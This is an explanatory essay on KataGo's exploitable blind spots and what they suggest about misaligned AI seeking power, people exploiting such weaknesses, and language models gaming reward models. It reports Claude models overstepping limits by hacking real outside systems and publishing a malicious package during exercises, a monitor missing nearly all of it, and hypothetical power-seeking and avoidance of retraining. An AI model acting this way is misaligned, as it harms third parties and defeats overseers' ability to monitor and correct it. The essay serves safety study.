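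KataGo's uneven competence also led people to question whether it should be called superhuman. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Wu says strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who led the research on the attacks, says his team had started to use the term "typically superhuman".

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* takes the stricter view, arguing that a win counts wherever the player's knowledge came from. Somebody who beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with an opening found by a computer would still have beaten Carlsen. A commenter objected that the Go attack took far more computation than ordinary preparation. If the preparation involved millions of queries to a perfect simulation of Carlsen, the commenter thought, it would be "pretty borderline" whether the person or the computer had won.

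Tseng and colleagues define a more precise standard, human robustness, which requires a system to be consistently superhuman. The standard has different levels for amateurs, professionals and world champions. None of the programs they tested met even the weakest version.

The disagreement is mostly about words, as both sides accept that KataGo beats professionals who play normally and loses to amateurs who know the trick. Wu's phrasing is the most useful because it specifies the kind of performance. KataGo shows that a system can beat every expert and still make mistakes a novice would avoid, but the word "superhuman" on its own can lead people to assume otherwise.

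### Blind spots in people

People also have blind spots that can last for years. A commenter on the hot mess paper describes someone who keeps making the same kind of commitment and abandoning it, without noticing that the approach doesn't work. But in a game with a clear result, a person who loses a large ring of stones once or twice usually becomes suspicious and works out what went wrong. Kellin Pelrine beat one KataGo-based bot game after game with the same basic trick, which no strong human player would have allowed.

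The comparison is not quite fair to KataGo, because its network does not change between games and so cannot learn to expect a repeated attack. Nobody can practise against a fixed copy of a person. If someone could, they might find strange weaknesses in professionals too. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* expresses doubt that a weak player could exploit them, and expects that only another top grandmaster could exploit any flaw in Carlsen's chess.

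People also learn more from each correction. A novice who has heard the defence explained will recognise a ring of another size or in another part of the board. KataGo can only learn from more games, and little of what it learns about one kind of ring transfers to another.

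## Whether blind spots would stop a misaligned system from gaining power

Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a misaligned system might try to get them. It might also expect people to retrain it or switch it off if they discovered its goals, which would give it another reason to seek power.

KataGo's losses suggest a hopeful argument, that such a system would defeat itself:

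1. A misaligned system capable of seeking power will have blind spots.
2. Its plans will run into them.
3. The resulting errors will be decisive.
4. It will not recover in time.

The argument requires all four premises to be true. If each were 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true would be only 41%. Blind spots would also have to stop every attempt to gain power. If they stopped each attempt with a probability of 90%, the probability that ten independent attempts would all fail would be only 35%.

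### Whether such a system would have blind spots

Before the attacks on KataGo, some people thought that nobody could see a superhuman program's mistakes. A text on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, compares spotting AlphaGo's mistakes to spotting an exploitable pattern in share prices by eye. The comparison is still reasonable for KataGo's ordinary moves, but amateurs can easily see that it should save its ring of stones.

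FAR AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives the best support for expecting blind spots in more powerful systems. The researchers knew of no machine learning system performing a non-trivial task that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. They guessed that there was a 20% chance that, before transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did), developers would learn to build systems that nobody can exploit to cause a catastrophe. They gave a 45% chance that this would happen afterwards and a 35% chance that it would never happen. On these figures, the first transformative systems have an 80% chance of being exploitable. The figures are subjective and date from March 2023, but language models still fail some easy questions almost every time.

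The best objection is that defenders sometimes win permanently. The same essay cites cryptography, where codebreakers kept defeating new ciphers for centuries. The Data Encryption Standard, which dates from 1975, had been broken by 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, had withstood more than two decades of scrutiny when the essay appeared. A system that could seize power would probably also be good at AI research, and could look for its own flaws. Its developers would also remove many of them for commercial reasons, without knowing that the system was misaligned. Blind spots are therefore likely in the first systems that could seek power, but less certain in later ones.

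### Chance and intent

A bid for power would take a system into situations unlike any in its training, which is the best reason to expect blind spots in its plans. KataGo played tens of millions of complete games against itself, but no system can practise taking over a society and see how each attempt turns out.

However, a blind spot does no harm until the system encounters it. Suppose a fatal situation arises by chance in 0.1% of contests, which is the upper limit David Wu gave for large, unsafe rings in his comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The probability of surviving *n* contests is then 0.999^n. Against an opponent who knows about the blind spot and wins 97% of the time, the rate at which Wang and colleagues' trained adversary beat KataGo, the probability is 0.03^n.

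| Contests | Survival if fatal situations arise by chance | Survival against an informed opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 3% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 90% | practically zero |
| 693 | 50% | practically zero |

The system has the same flaw in both columns. The difference comes entirely from whether the opponent is trying to reach it.

The calculation assumes that one loss ends the attempt, that the odds never change and that the system learns nothing. It also counts every ring that forms by chance as a loss, although an ordinary opponent might not notice the opportunity. The 97% figure applies to a KataGo network without ring training, against an adversary that had practised on it.

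The contests must also be independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Suppose instead that the opponent's method always works against 97% of systems and never against the other 3%. A system would then have a 3% chance of surviving, whether it faced two contests or two hundred. Whenever the odds differ between systems, a long run of survival is more likely than the simple formula predicts.

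Other changes make survival less likely. If each of the 100 contests had just a 1% chance of involving an informed opponent, the probability of surviving them all would fall from 90% to 34%. A system may also have many blind spots. If it had fifty, and each arose independently by chance in 0.1% of contests, the system would fail in about 5% of contests and have less than a 1% chance of surviving 100 of them. A Go program that lost one game in 20 to ordinary opponents would still be very strong, so excellent average performance is not enough to survive a long series of contests in which any loss is fatal.

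A patient system whose plan had few risky steps could plausibly avoid its blind spots by luck. Luck would probably not be enough if the plan had hundreds of such steps, or if the system faced even a few opponents who knew about its blind spots.

### What one error would cost

A Go player who loses a large ring of stones usually loses the game. A secret bid for power might fail just as easily, because people could shut the system down if they discovered even one step.

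A player who is far enough ahead can survive a disaster, as a KataGo-based bot did in its only win over Kellin Pelrine. The FAR AI essay distinguishes catastrophic errors from bounded ones, such as a flaw that always lets other parties get 10% more out of a trade. A system could tolerate many bounded errors. Whether one blunder would be decisive depends on how far ahead of people the system would be, which is a central dispute in the debate about AI risk.

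Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives several reasons to doubt that an AI system's lead over people would be overwhelming. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) People owe most of their power to knowledge and tools that others have accumulated, and much less to individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. We should therefore not expect a system somewhat cleverer than any person to outdo a whole society.

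Grace also notes that clever people do not dominate everyone else. Someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence. A cleverer planner could make only slightly more complicated schemes work, because the world is too uncertain to predict much further. Taking over the world would also require so many resources that it is a poor way to achieve most goals, and a system might do better by working within the rules.

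Grace's critics have reasonable replies. A commenter on the essay points out that such income studies seldom cover people with an IQ far above 130, where intelligence may matter most. They add that an AI only slightly better than people at business could outcompete most of them almost at once. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* examines Grace's objections from the point of view of someone who still thinks superhuman systems will probably have goals, that those goals will probably be bad, and that the systems could overpower humanity.

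Another reply is that Grace's points about slightly superhuman systems matter little in the long run, because developers will keep building stronger ones. Grace would answer that people improve too. They will have the latest AI tools, so a rival system will have to beat people using those tools, not today's unaided people.

Blind spots add the most protection if the truth lies between these positions and the system is only just capable of taking over. If Grace is right about the lead, a single blunder could well be decisive, but the system would struggle to take power even without one. If the lead is enormous, the system could probably survive the blunder.

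### Whether the system would recover

A system cannot correct an error that it has not detected. KataGo usually detects the threat to its ring of stones only when it is too late, and it cannot adjust its play after a loss. Its developers had to fix the weakness themselves, and they only partly succeeded.

KataGo is unusually poor at learning once its training has ended. A more general system could investigate a surprising failure, record what happened, ask another program for a second opinion or train a new version of itself. The FAR AI essay suggests that it may be easier to detect exploitation and learn to resist it than to avoid every weakness in advance. However, an opponent could deliberately feed misleading experience to a system that learns this way.

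The time available matters as much as the ability to learn. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the views that AI will spread slowly and that strict "speed limits" hold back its progress. If it is right, a system might repair a weakness before people understood it. Slower progress would give people more time to notice failed attempts to gain power and respond. But even if they deleted the system responsible, a later one might learn from public accounts of what went wrong.

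### What a Go board leaves out

In several ways, a blind spot does less harm in the world than on a Go board. KataGo has to play each game to the end and cannot refuse the kinds of fights it handles badly. A system in the world could retreat, wait or pursue its goal somewhere else. It could also give tasks it does poorly to a person or an ordinary computer program, whereas KataGo cannot get help counting liberties. And it might lose in one place but keep its gains elsewhere.

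Freedom to choose its fights helps a system only with weaknesses it has detected. KataGo rated the ring fights as won, so it would have entered them even if it had been free to avoid them.

The world is also much harder than Go. Both players can see the whole board, and KataGo can use the rules to work out exactly which position will follow each move. A system seeking power would have to guess what people know and how they would react, while laws, technology and alliances changed around it. It would face many opponents at once, possibly including other AI systems, and a blind spot could defeat it even if only one of them happened to find it. It would be unable to undo some errors or try again after learning from them.

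Grace compares AI systems with corporations, which also pursue goals that differ from most people's and can do far more than any individual. Corporations seek power and cause serious problems, yet people and other organisations have mostly kept them under control. The comparison is limited because corporations consist of people, who may refuse to cooperate or report what they see. A system that could do all the work through copies of itself would not run this risk.

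Copies create a different one, since they would all have the same blind spots. Suppose a plan uses ten copies and each has a 10% chance of making a fatal error. These are the plan's chances of success:

| What the plan requires | If the errors are independent | If all copies fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy succeeds | 35% | 90% |
| At least one copy succeeds | almost 100% | 90% |

A shared blind spot therefore helps a plan in which a single mistake would expose every copy, because either all the copies make the mistake or none do, but it hurts a plan that relies on backups. It also makes the copies poor at checking each other's work, since one copy will probably miss what another missed.

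### How a blind spot can make a system more dangerous

A blind spot may also make a misaligned system more likely to try to seize power. Suppose the system would try only if it thought it had a good chance of success. If it wrongly estimated its chances at 99%, as KataGo does in lost positions, it might make an attempt that a better-informed system would avoid, and even a failed attempt could do terrible harm.

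Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes four incidents that year in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, where it had to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products.

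Claude Mythos 5 spent most of one exercise trying to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, found a disposable email service and eventually opened an account. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. The model described its surroundings as a simulation throughout.

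Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly. When the researchers showed other copies of the model each piece of output from the run separately, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. But during the run, the model clearly recognised such evidence at about 1% of its steps. It often treated signs of reality as proof of how elaborate the simulation was.

The researchers also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect anyone outside. Soon after deciding to upload the package, the model acknowledged this in about 88% of answers. The share had fallen to around 15% by action 250, and it was near zero when the model published the package about 1,150 actions later.

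This is only partly like KataGo's blind spot, because some of the evidence points to recklessness rather than an honest mistake. At one point in the run, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It was also twice as likely to admit possible harm in what it took to be a private note. In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and accepted the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation. The September assessment withdrew that judgement.

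Still, the belief seems to have mattered. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The hopeful argument therefore depends heavily on what a blind spot is about. An error about how to break into computers would have hindered the model, but this one was about whether anyone would get hurt, so it left the model's hacking skills intact and weakened a reason to stop using them.

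In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. Four separate runs attacked the company, so running the model again did not correct the mistake.

An unreleased research model stopped by itself after it recognised the name of a real company. This may have been luck, because it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point. If every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would more likely than not stop within 130 actions. If the same misreading of its environment shaped every decision, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. The model was much better at recognising the problem when someone else raised it. When told that it had been explaining away evidence that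 its environment was real, it at least partly agreed in every answer, and in 28% of answers it changed its mind about where it was.

Anthropic found no single cause. One possibility is that many of the models' training tasks are simulations, so concluding "this is simulated" is usually correct during training. KataGo's way of judging groups may likewise have survived because it almost always worked in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which British government testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it again took unauthorised actions, so the configuration error cannot be the whole explanation.

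None of the models in the four incidents was trying to gain power. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between copies and no attempt to hide what had happened. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are newer models. The incidents are evidence that capable systems can do damage while badly misjudging their situation, but they are weak evidence about what a system with its own long-term goals would do.

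A powerful model could also exploit the blind spots of the weaker "helper" models that train or check it, which is the main worry in the FAR AI essay. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a Claude model, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

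## Whether people could use blind spots against a misaligned system

Even if a misaligned system never ran into its blind spots by chance, people might be able to lead it into one. An amateur who had learned a single trick beat a KataGo-based bot that had nine extra stones. If something similar worked on a misaligned system, people could stop it without being cleverer than it. Five things would have to be true:

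1. People find a blind spot in the system.
2. Nobody, including the system itself, repairs it before they use it.
3. They can bring about the situation in which the system makes its error.
4. The error costs the system enough to stop it.
5. They have good reason to expect the method to work on the first attempt.

Wang and colleagues met all five conditions in Go, but the conditions were easy to meet with KataGo. It was a fixed program that anyone could download, they could play it as often as they liked, and losing a game used up only computing time.

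### Finding the weakness

Believing that a system has blind spots is much easier than finding one, and the belief alone would not have helped anyone beat KataGo. Adam Gleave recalled that when he started the Go project, around half the people who gave him an opinion thought he was extremely unlikely to find a weakness. The other half thought that weaknesses obviously existed and that there was no point in demonstrating one.

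The researchers' adversary found the ring attack, which exploits an error in the superhuman program KataGo, even though the adversary had a much smaller network and played ordinary Go like a beginner. This gives some reason for optimism that people might be able to search for a very capable system's weaknesses with a less capable one, which they would have less reason to distrust.

In a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought people could have found the ring attack without such a search. The commenter believed that a team's first thousand ideas would include the possibility that a program might miscount the liberties of a circular group. If each idea took one player a week to test, 100 good players could test all thousand in ten weeks.

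Another commenter replied that users of strong open-source Go programs had not found this tactic in the six or so years the programs had existed. The programs had many enthusiastic users, some of whom would have been looking for tactics that work against computers.

The reply also drew on experience with software. If ten reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a flaw, they would all miss it only 0.1% of the time. In practice, people tend to check the same places and overlook the same things. Automated searches therefore keep finding flaws that human reviewers missed for years, such as a July 2023 flaw in AMD processors that let a program read other programs' data.

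The reply is more convincing, because Go players went so long without finding the attack. But after the researchers published it, players found other rings that KataGo misjudged. People may need a machine to find the first example of a weakness, but much less help to find variations on it.

### Getting a copy that holds still

One commenter in the same forum discussion found it exciting that an amateur with a weird tactic had beaten a Go program. Such programs had seemed to the commenter to be in Go what advanced AI might be in the world, "an overwhelming power no human being can prevail against". The commenter took the win as a sign that AI progress was more likely to stall than to run away suddenly.

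The commenter who doubted that people could have found the attack unaided drew the opposite conclusion about safety. Finding the exploit took a long search against a fixed copy of the system, and the commenter asked how anyone would get a hostile system to "hold still long enough" to copy it and run such slow, resource-intensive attacks. The commenter added that a system that regularly trained larger versions of itself would be mostly immune to old exploits.

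On this view, blind spots mainly help attackers of well-behaved systems. Companies release these systems in fixed versions or sell access to them, and an attacker's queries could easily go unnoticed among billions of others. The attacker could search until one method worked, and might need it to work only once. A company could run several different systems so that no single exploit worked on all of them, but it would have to pay for training and checking each one.

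This argument is strong for a system that has been out of its developers' control for some time. A company that still runs the system has the network's weights, which Wang and colleagues chose not to use, and can replay any situation as often as it likes. Anthropic replayed recorded runs of Claude Mythos 5 after the model had broken into outside systems. If a system copied itself to other computers, the company would normally still have the original, and the copy would be identical to it until one of them changed.

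But a company that controls a system and knows it is misaligned can switch it off. It would need an exploit only after losing control, so a saved copy would be most useful soon after an escape, before the escaped system had changed much.

### Whether the weakness would survive retraining

KataGo's later networks give some idea of how long a weakness might last. They resisted the original adversary, which supports the forum reply in one respect, but retrained adversaries still beat them.

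These results address only part of the objection. New attacks took little compute, but the researchers needed a frozen copy of each new network to develop them. If a system retrained itself and each update closed the old weakness, people would have to find a new attack before the next update. The last attack on KataGo took 293 V100 days of extra training, or about three days if 100 V100 chips could share the work perfectly. If the system replaced itself every 30 days and people obtained each version immediately, they would have a working attack about 90% of the time. They would never have one if the system replaced itself every two days or if they could not obtain the new versions.

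However, an update does not necessarily remove an old weakness. Several years of ordinary training made KataGo much stronger without correcting the mistake, and its later networks improved on it because David Wu had added rings to their training. The forum reply's claim that newer, larger versions will automatically outgrow old exploits is therefore too strong. A system that had not discovered its error could train many successors that shared it.

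A misaligned system might also have a reason to avoid retraining if, like the people training it, it could not be sure that a successor would have the goals it wanted.

People would have to keep the weakness secret, which conflicts with other good aims. A company that finds a serious flaw in its product should normally fix it, because criminals may find it too, and leaving it open as a safeguard would put users at risk. Governments face a similar choice over flaws in ordinary software. The US National Security Agency developed an attack on a flaw in Windows and kept it secret, but the attack leaked in 2017 and the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world.

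### Practising on a relative

People who couldn't get a copy of the system might practise on a related one, such as an earlier version. The adversary trained against KataGo won only about 6% of its games against Leela Zero, but Kellin Pelrine won most of his games against it. He needed only a few games of trial and error to adapt, according to Gleave's 2023 essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*.

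How useful a 6% success rate is depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If people could keep trying and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would have about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failure alerted the system, people would have only the original 6% chance. Pelrine also had a few games of trial and error, which a real opponent might not allow.

Practicing against a related system helps only if both systems have the same weakness. Systems with similar training plausibly do, since Go programs by different developers misjudge the same ring-shaped groups of stones, and different companies' language models get some of the same easy questions wrong. A shared weakness becomes less likely as a system retrains itself on its own experience.

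### Making the error count, the first time

Even a well-known weakness might give people little control over a misaligned system. Gleave's essay describes a hypothetical self-driving car trained on faulty rewards. The car gets 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 10 for crashing, but it gets 3 for circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs. Someone could use the stickers to waste the passengers' time but not to make the car crash. A misaligned system might likewise have many weaknesses that let people slow it down but none that let them stop it.

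Setting up a decisive error could also be dangerous. KataGo's adversary gives up much of the board to build its trap and loses heavily if the trap fails. People who tried to trap a misaligned system by letting it gain an advantage would take the same kind of risk, but they could not try again if they failed.

They would therefore want to be confident before they tried. If a method worked in ten out of ten independent trials on a copy, they could be 95% confident that its true success rate on the copy was at least 74%. With 100 successes in 100 trials, the figure rises to 97%.

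But these trials only show how well the method works on the copy under test conditions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the real system still shares the weakness, and the method works 97% of the time if it does and 6% if it does not. The overall chance of success is then about 52%, and perfecting the method on the copy could raise it only to 53%. The uncertainty about whether the real system shares the weakness would be hard to remove, because a simulated emergency only resembles a real one, whereas a Go position is the same in a test and in a match.

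People would have the best chance against a system that had recently escaped and had not changed, if they had studied a saved copy and already knew a weakness that would let them regain control. A system that had been free for months and had retrained itself could meet none of the five conditions.

### How a system in training exploits its judge

A system in training can meet these conditions much more easily when the weakness is in the AI that judges it. The main concern of Gleave's essay is that a system will learn to exploit the blind spots of its "helpers", the AI systems that train or check it.

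A common example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train language models. People cannot rate every answer that a model produces during training. They instead compare some pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the usual formula turns the scores into a prediction:

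P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time.

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This works well as long as the scores agree with people's judgement. But the reward model was trained on a limited number of comparisons, so it will overrate some unusual answers. When the language model produces one by chance, the high score makes similar answers more likely, which leads to more high scores. The language model doesn't need to understand the reward model or intend to deceive anyone. KataGo's adversary found the ring attack in much the same way, as training over many games made winning moves more likely.

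One lesson that a forum user drew from the Go attack was "Don't give your adversary a simulator of yourself they can train against". Training with a reward model does exactly this:

| | People against a misaligned system | A language model in training against a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness | They need a copy or a close relative | It receives scores for a huge number of answers |
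| Keeping it open | The system may retrain itself | It stays open until developers update the reward model |
| Bringing the situation about | The system may not cooperate | The language model writes the answers |
| Gaining from it | Only a decisive error is enough | Any undeserved increase in score counts |
| Succeeding the first time | One failure may end the attempt | A failed answer costs almost nothing |

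*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), a later article from FAR AI, predicts that future training will still involve optimising a "student" model against the output of a "teacher" model.

As a partial defence, developers can penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training with this penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

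Suppose that nearly all of the original model's answers are sensible and score 2, while one in a billion is gibberish that the reward model mistakenly scores at 5. With β = 1, gibberish is still about 50 million times less likely than a sensible answer after training. With β = 0.1, it is about 10,000 times more likely. The penalty therefore protects well when developers want modest changes, but less well when they want the model to behave very differently from the original. The example is plausible because, according to Gleave's essay, reward models for language have given high scores to gibberish even after developers updated them during training.

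### Other ways of using helpers

The danger depends on how developers use the helper. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates several approaches by how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how strongly training would push it to do so. The ratings are subjective:

| Approach | Ability | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model's scores | Medium | High | High |
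| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, then repeated improvement by consulting copies of the system | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing the system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation training is relatively safe because it doesn't reward the system for a high score, but the system reaches only about human performance. Letting it consult copies of itself could raise its performance above that level. The system would have a reason to avoid questions that might confuse the copies, but one bad answer could still spread to everything that depended on it.

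Auditing is safer than scoring because the system gets no reward for passing. But Gleave points out that companies will be reluctant to abandon an expensive system after one failed check. They will probably adjust the training and test again, which gives a flawed system more chances to pass. If an audit misses a misaligned system 10% of the time, and a company tests ten misaligned versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%.

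The essay gives an example from image recognition in which training improved a test result much more than it improved the networks' real resistance to attack. Researchers trained networks to resist small, deliberate changes to images. The networks then withstood the usual attacks but still failed on altered images made with a different network.

### Whether exploitation only costs more feedback

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Gleave that an exploitable reward model mainly makes training less efficient. People keep checking samples of the language model's answers. When it starts to exploit the reward model, they give the bad answers low ratings, the developers update the reward model, and training continues. The reward model only has to be mostly right about the answers that the language model currently produces, rather than right about every possible answer.

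On this account, a worse reward model just needs correcting more often. Greenblatt expected this to stay manageable because larger models seemed to need less human feedback to learn the same thing, and because companies have strong commercial reasons to fix failures that make their products worse. He also pointed to direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

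Gleave accepted much of this for ordinary training with human feedback. At worst, he wrote, the language model would keep moving from one exploit to another, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. But he thought the amount of feedback needed could matter enormously, and that it might grow either in proportion to the complexity of the task or exponentially.

Suppose that exploits are combinations of 20 features, each either present or absent. Twenty corrections could be enough if the reward model learns a general lesson about each feature, but it will need more than a million if every combination requires a separate correction. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because training KataGo to defend against one kind of ring gave it little protection against the next.

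Gleave and Greenblatt also disagreed about the effect of rewarding bad behaviour before it is corrected. Gleave worried mainly that even a brief period of such rewards could develop a part of the system that works against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part or only make it better at fooling the training process. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to think that occasional practice at exploiting a reward model would much affect how the system behaves elsewhere. Who is right depends on how training generalises, which neither of them established.

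If Gleave is right, developers could reduce the danger by undoing the training that rewarded the exploit. He suggested that they train the language model for a while, collect people's ratings of the result and use them to update the reward model. They would then return the language model to its earlier state and repeat that stage with the better reward model. The finished model would not have learned from exploits that people caught during training. This would take more feedback and computation than ordinary training, and Greenblatt asked what safety benefit would justify it.

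### Work that people cannot judge

Greenblatt's reply assumes that people will recognise a bad answer when they see one. He acknowledged that people need to withstand attempts to fool them, but regarded this as a separate problem from the reward model's weaknesses.

People do not always recognise failure. Gleave's essay mentions a robot that learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it was not. The people rating it approved, so more of their ratings would have reinforced the trick. The essay also notes that evolution has given people plenty of practice at detecting manipulation, yet some cult members have given up their possessions, their freedom and even their lives.

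Gleave's main answer to Greenblatt is that when work is too complex for any person to judge, people cannot supply the correction on which the reply depends. Developers would then have to rely on AI overseers, whose blind spots could go unnoticed for much longer. Greenblatt thought his argument also covered methods in which AI systems debate each other or help people evaluate difficult work. Gleave considered this perhaps their most interesting disagreement.

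He also gave the best case he could see for Greenblatt's side, which is that an overseer might learn to answer "I don't know" to unusual inputs, as a careful person would, and pass them on for closer review. It would have to recognise inputs designed to fool it, which is still hard but probably easier than judging them all correctly.

The disagreement matters most if developers want systems that do much better than people. Gleave imagined a harmless model that had learned from human writing and needed much more training to surpass it. People could not rate its work fast enough, so developers would depend on a reward model, which the system would exploit. Another commenter doubted that so much extra training would be necessary, because predicting what people write may already require abilities the writers lack. If so, a little feedback could bring out those abilities.

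Greenblatt limited his argument to low-stakes work, where one mistake does no lasting harm and people have time to correct it. The argument doesn't cover a monitor that has to block catastrophic actions, because a single miss could allow a catastrophe. It is worrying, then, that the Anthropic monitor missed nearly all of Mythos 5's hacking.

### Recent evidence on reward models

Larger reward models still have this problem. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a language model trained to search for answers that reward models judge wrongly. It reliably exposed weaknesses in large, leading reward models, including Nemotron 340B, which has 340 billion parameters, thousands of times as many as KataGo. The two systems do very different work, so the comparison shows only that a trained attacker can still reliably find weaknesses in a much larger network.

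The researchers then added the answers they had found to the reward model's training data. This made the reward model more robust, reduced exploitation and made the later training of language models more stable. The result supports Greenblatt's expectation that correction works and suggests that an automated attacker can find many of the cases that need correcting before a language model exploits them.

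The experiment is weaker evidence that repeated correction would eventually produce a reward model without serious blind spots. The improved model would have to withstand new attackers trained against it, which KataGo failed to do. The experiment also doesn't address Gleave's concern about work that people cannot judge, because an automated search needs a reliable way to tell when a highly scored answer is bad.

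### When both sides are exploitable

People facing a misaligned system would probably have AI systems of their own, and the misaligned system could look for blind spots in those. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* lists this concern second, after the exploitation of helpers, and argues that even a well-intentioned system may be unable to keep hostile ones in check if they can trick it.

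The essay describes several ways the situation could become stable if developers never learn to build robust systems. Each side might hold back for fear of retaliation, as countries with nuclear weapons do. AI systems might agree not to exploit one another, perhaps by changing themselves to make it impossible, although others would find this hard to verify. One system might also gain such a large lead that weaker ones could not threaten it, which would concentrate power dangerously.

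Deterrence would be less reliable than it is with nuclear weapons. Few countries have them, and observers can usually tell where a missile came from. Many more people and systems could search for an exploit, and a victim might not know who used it.
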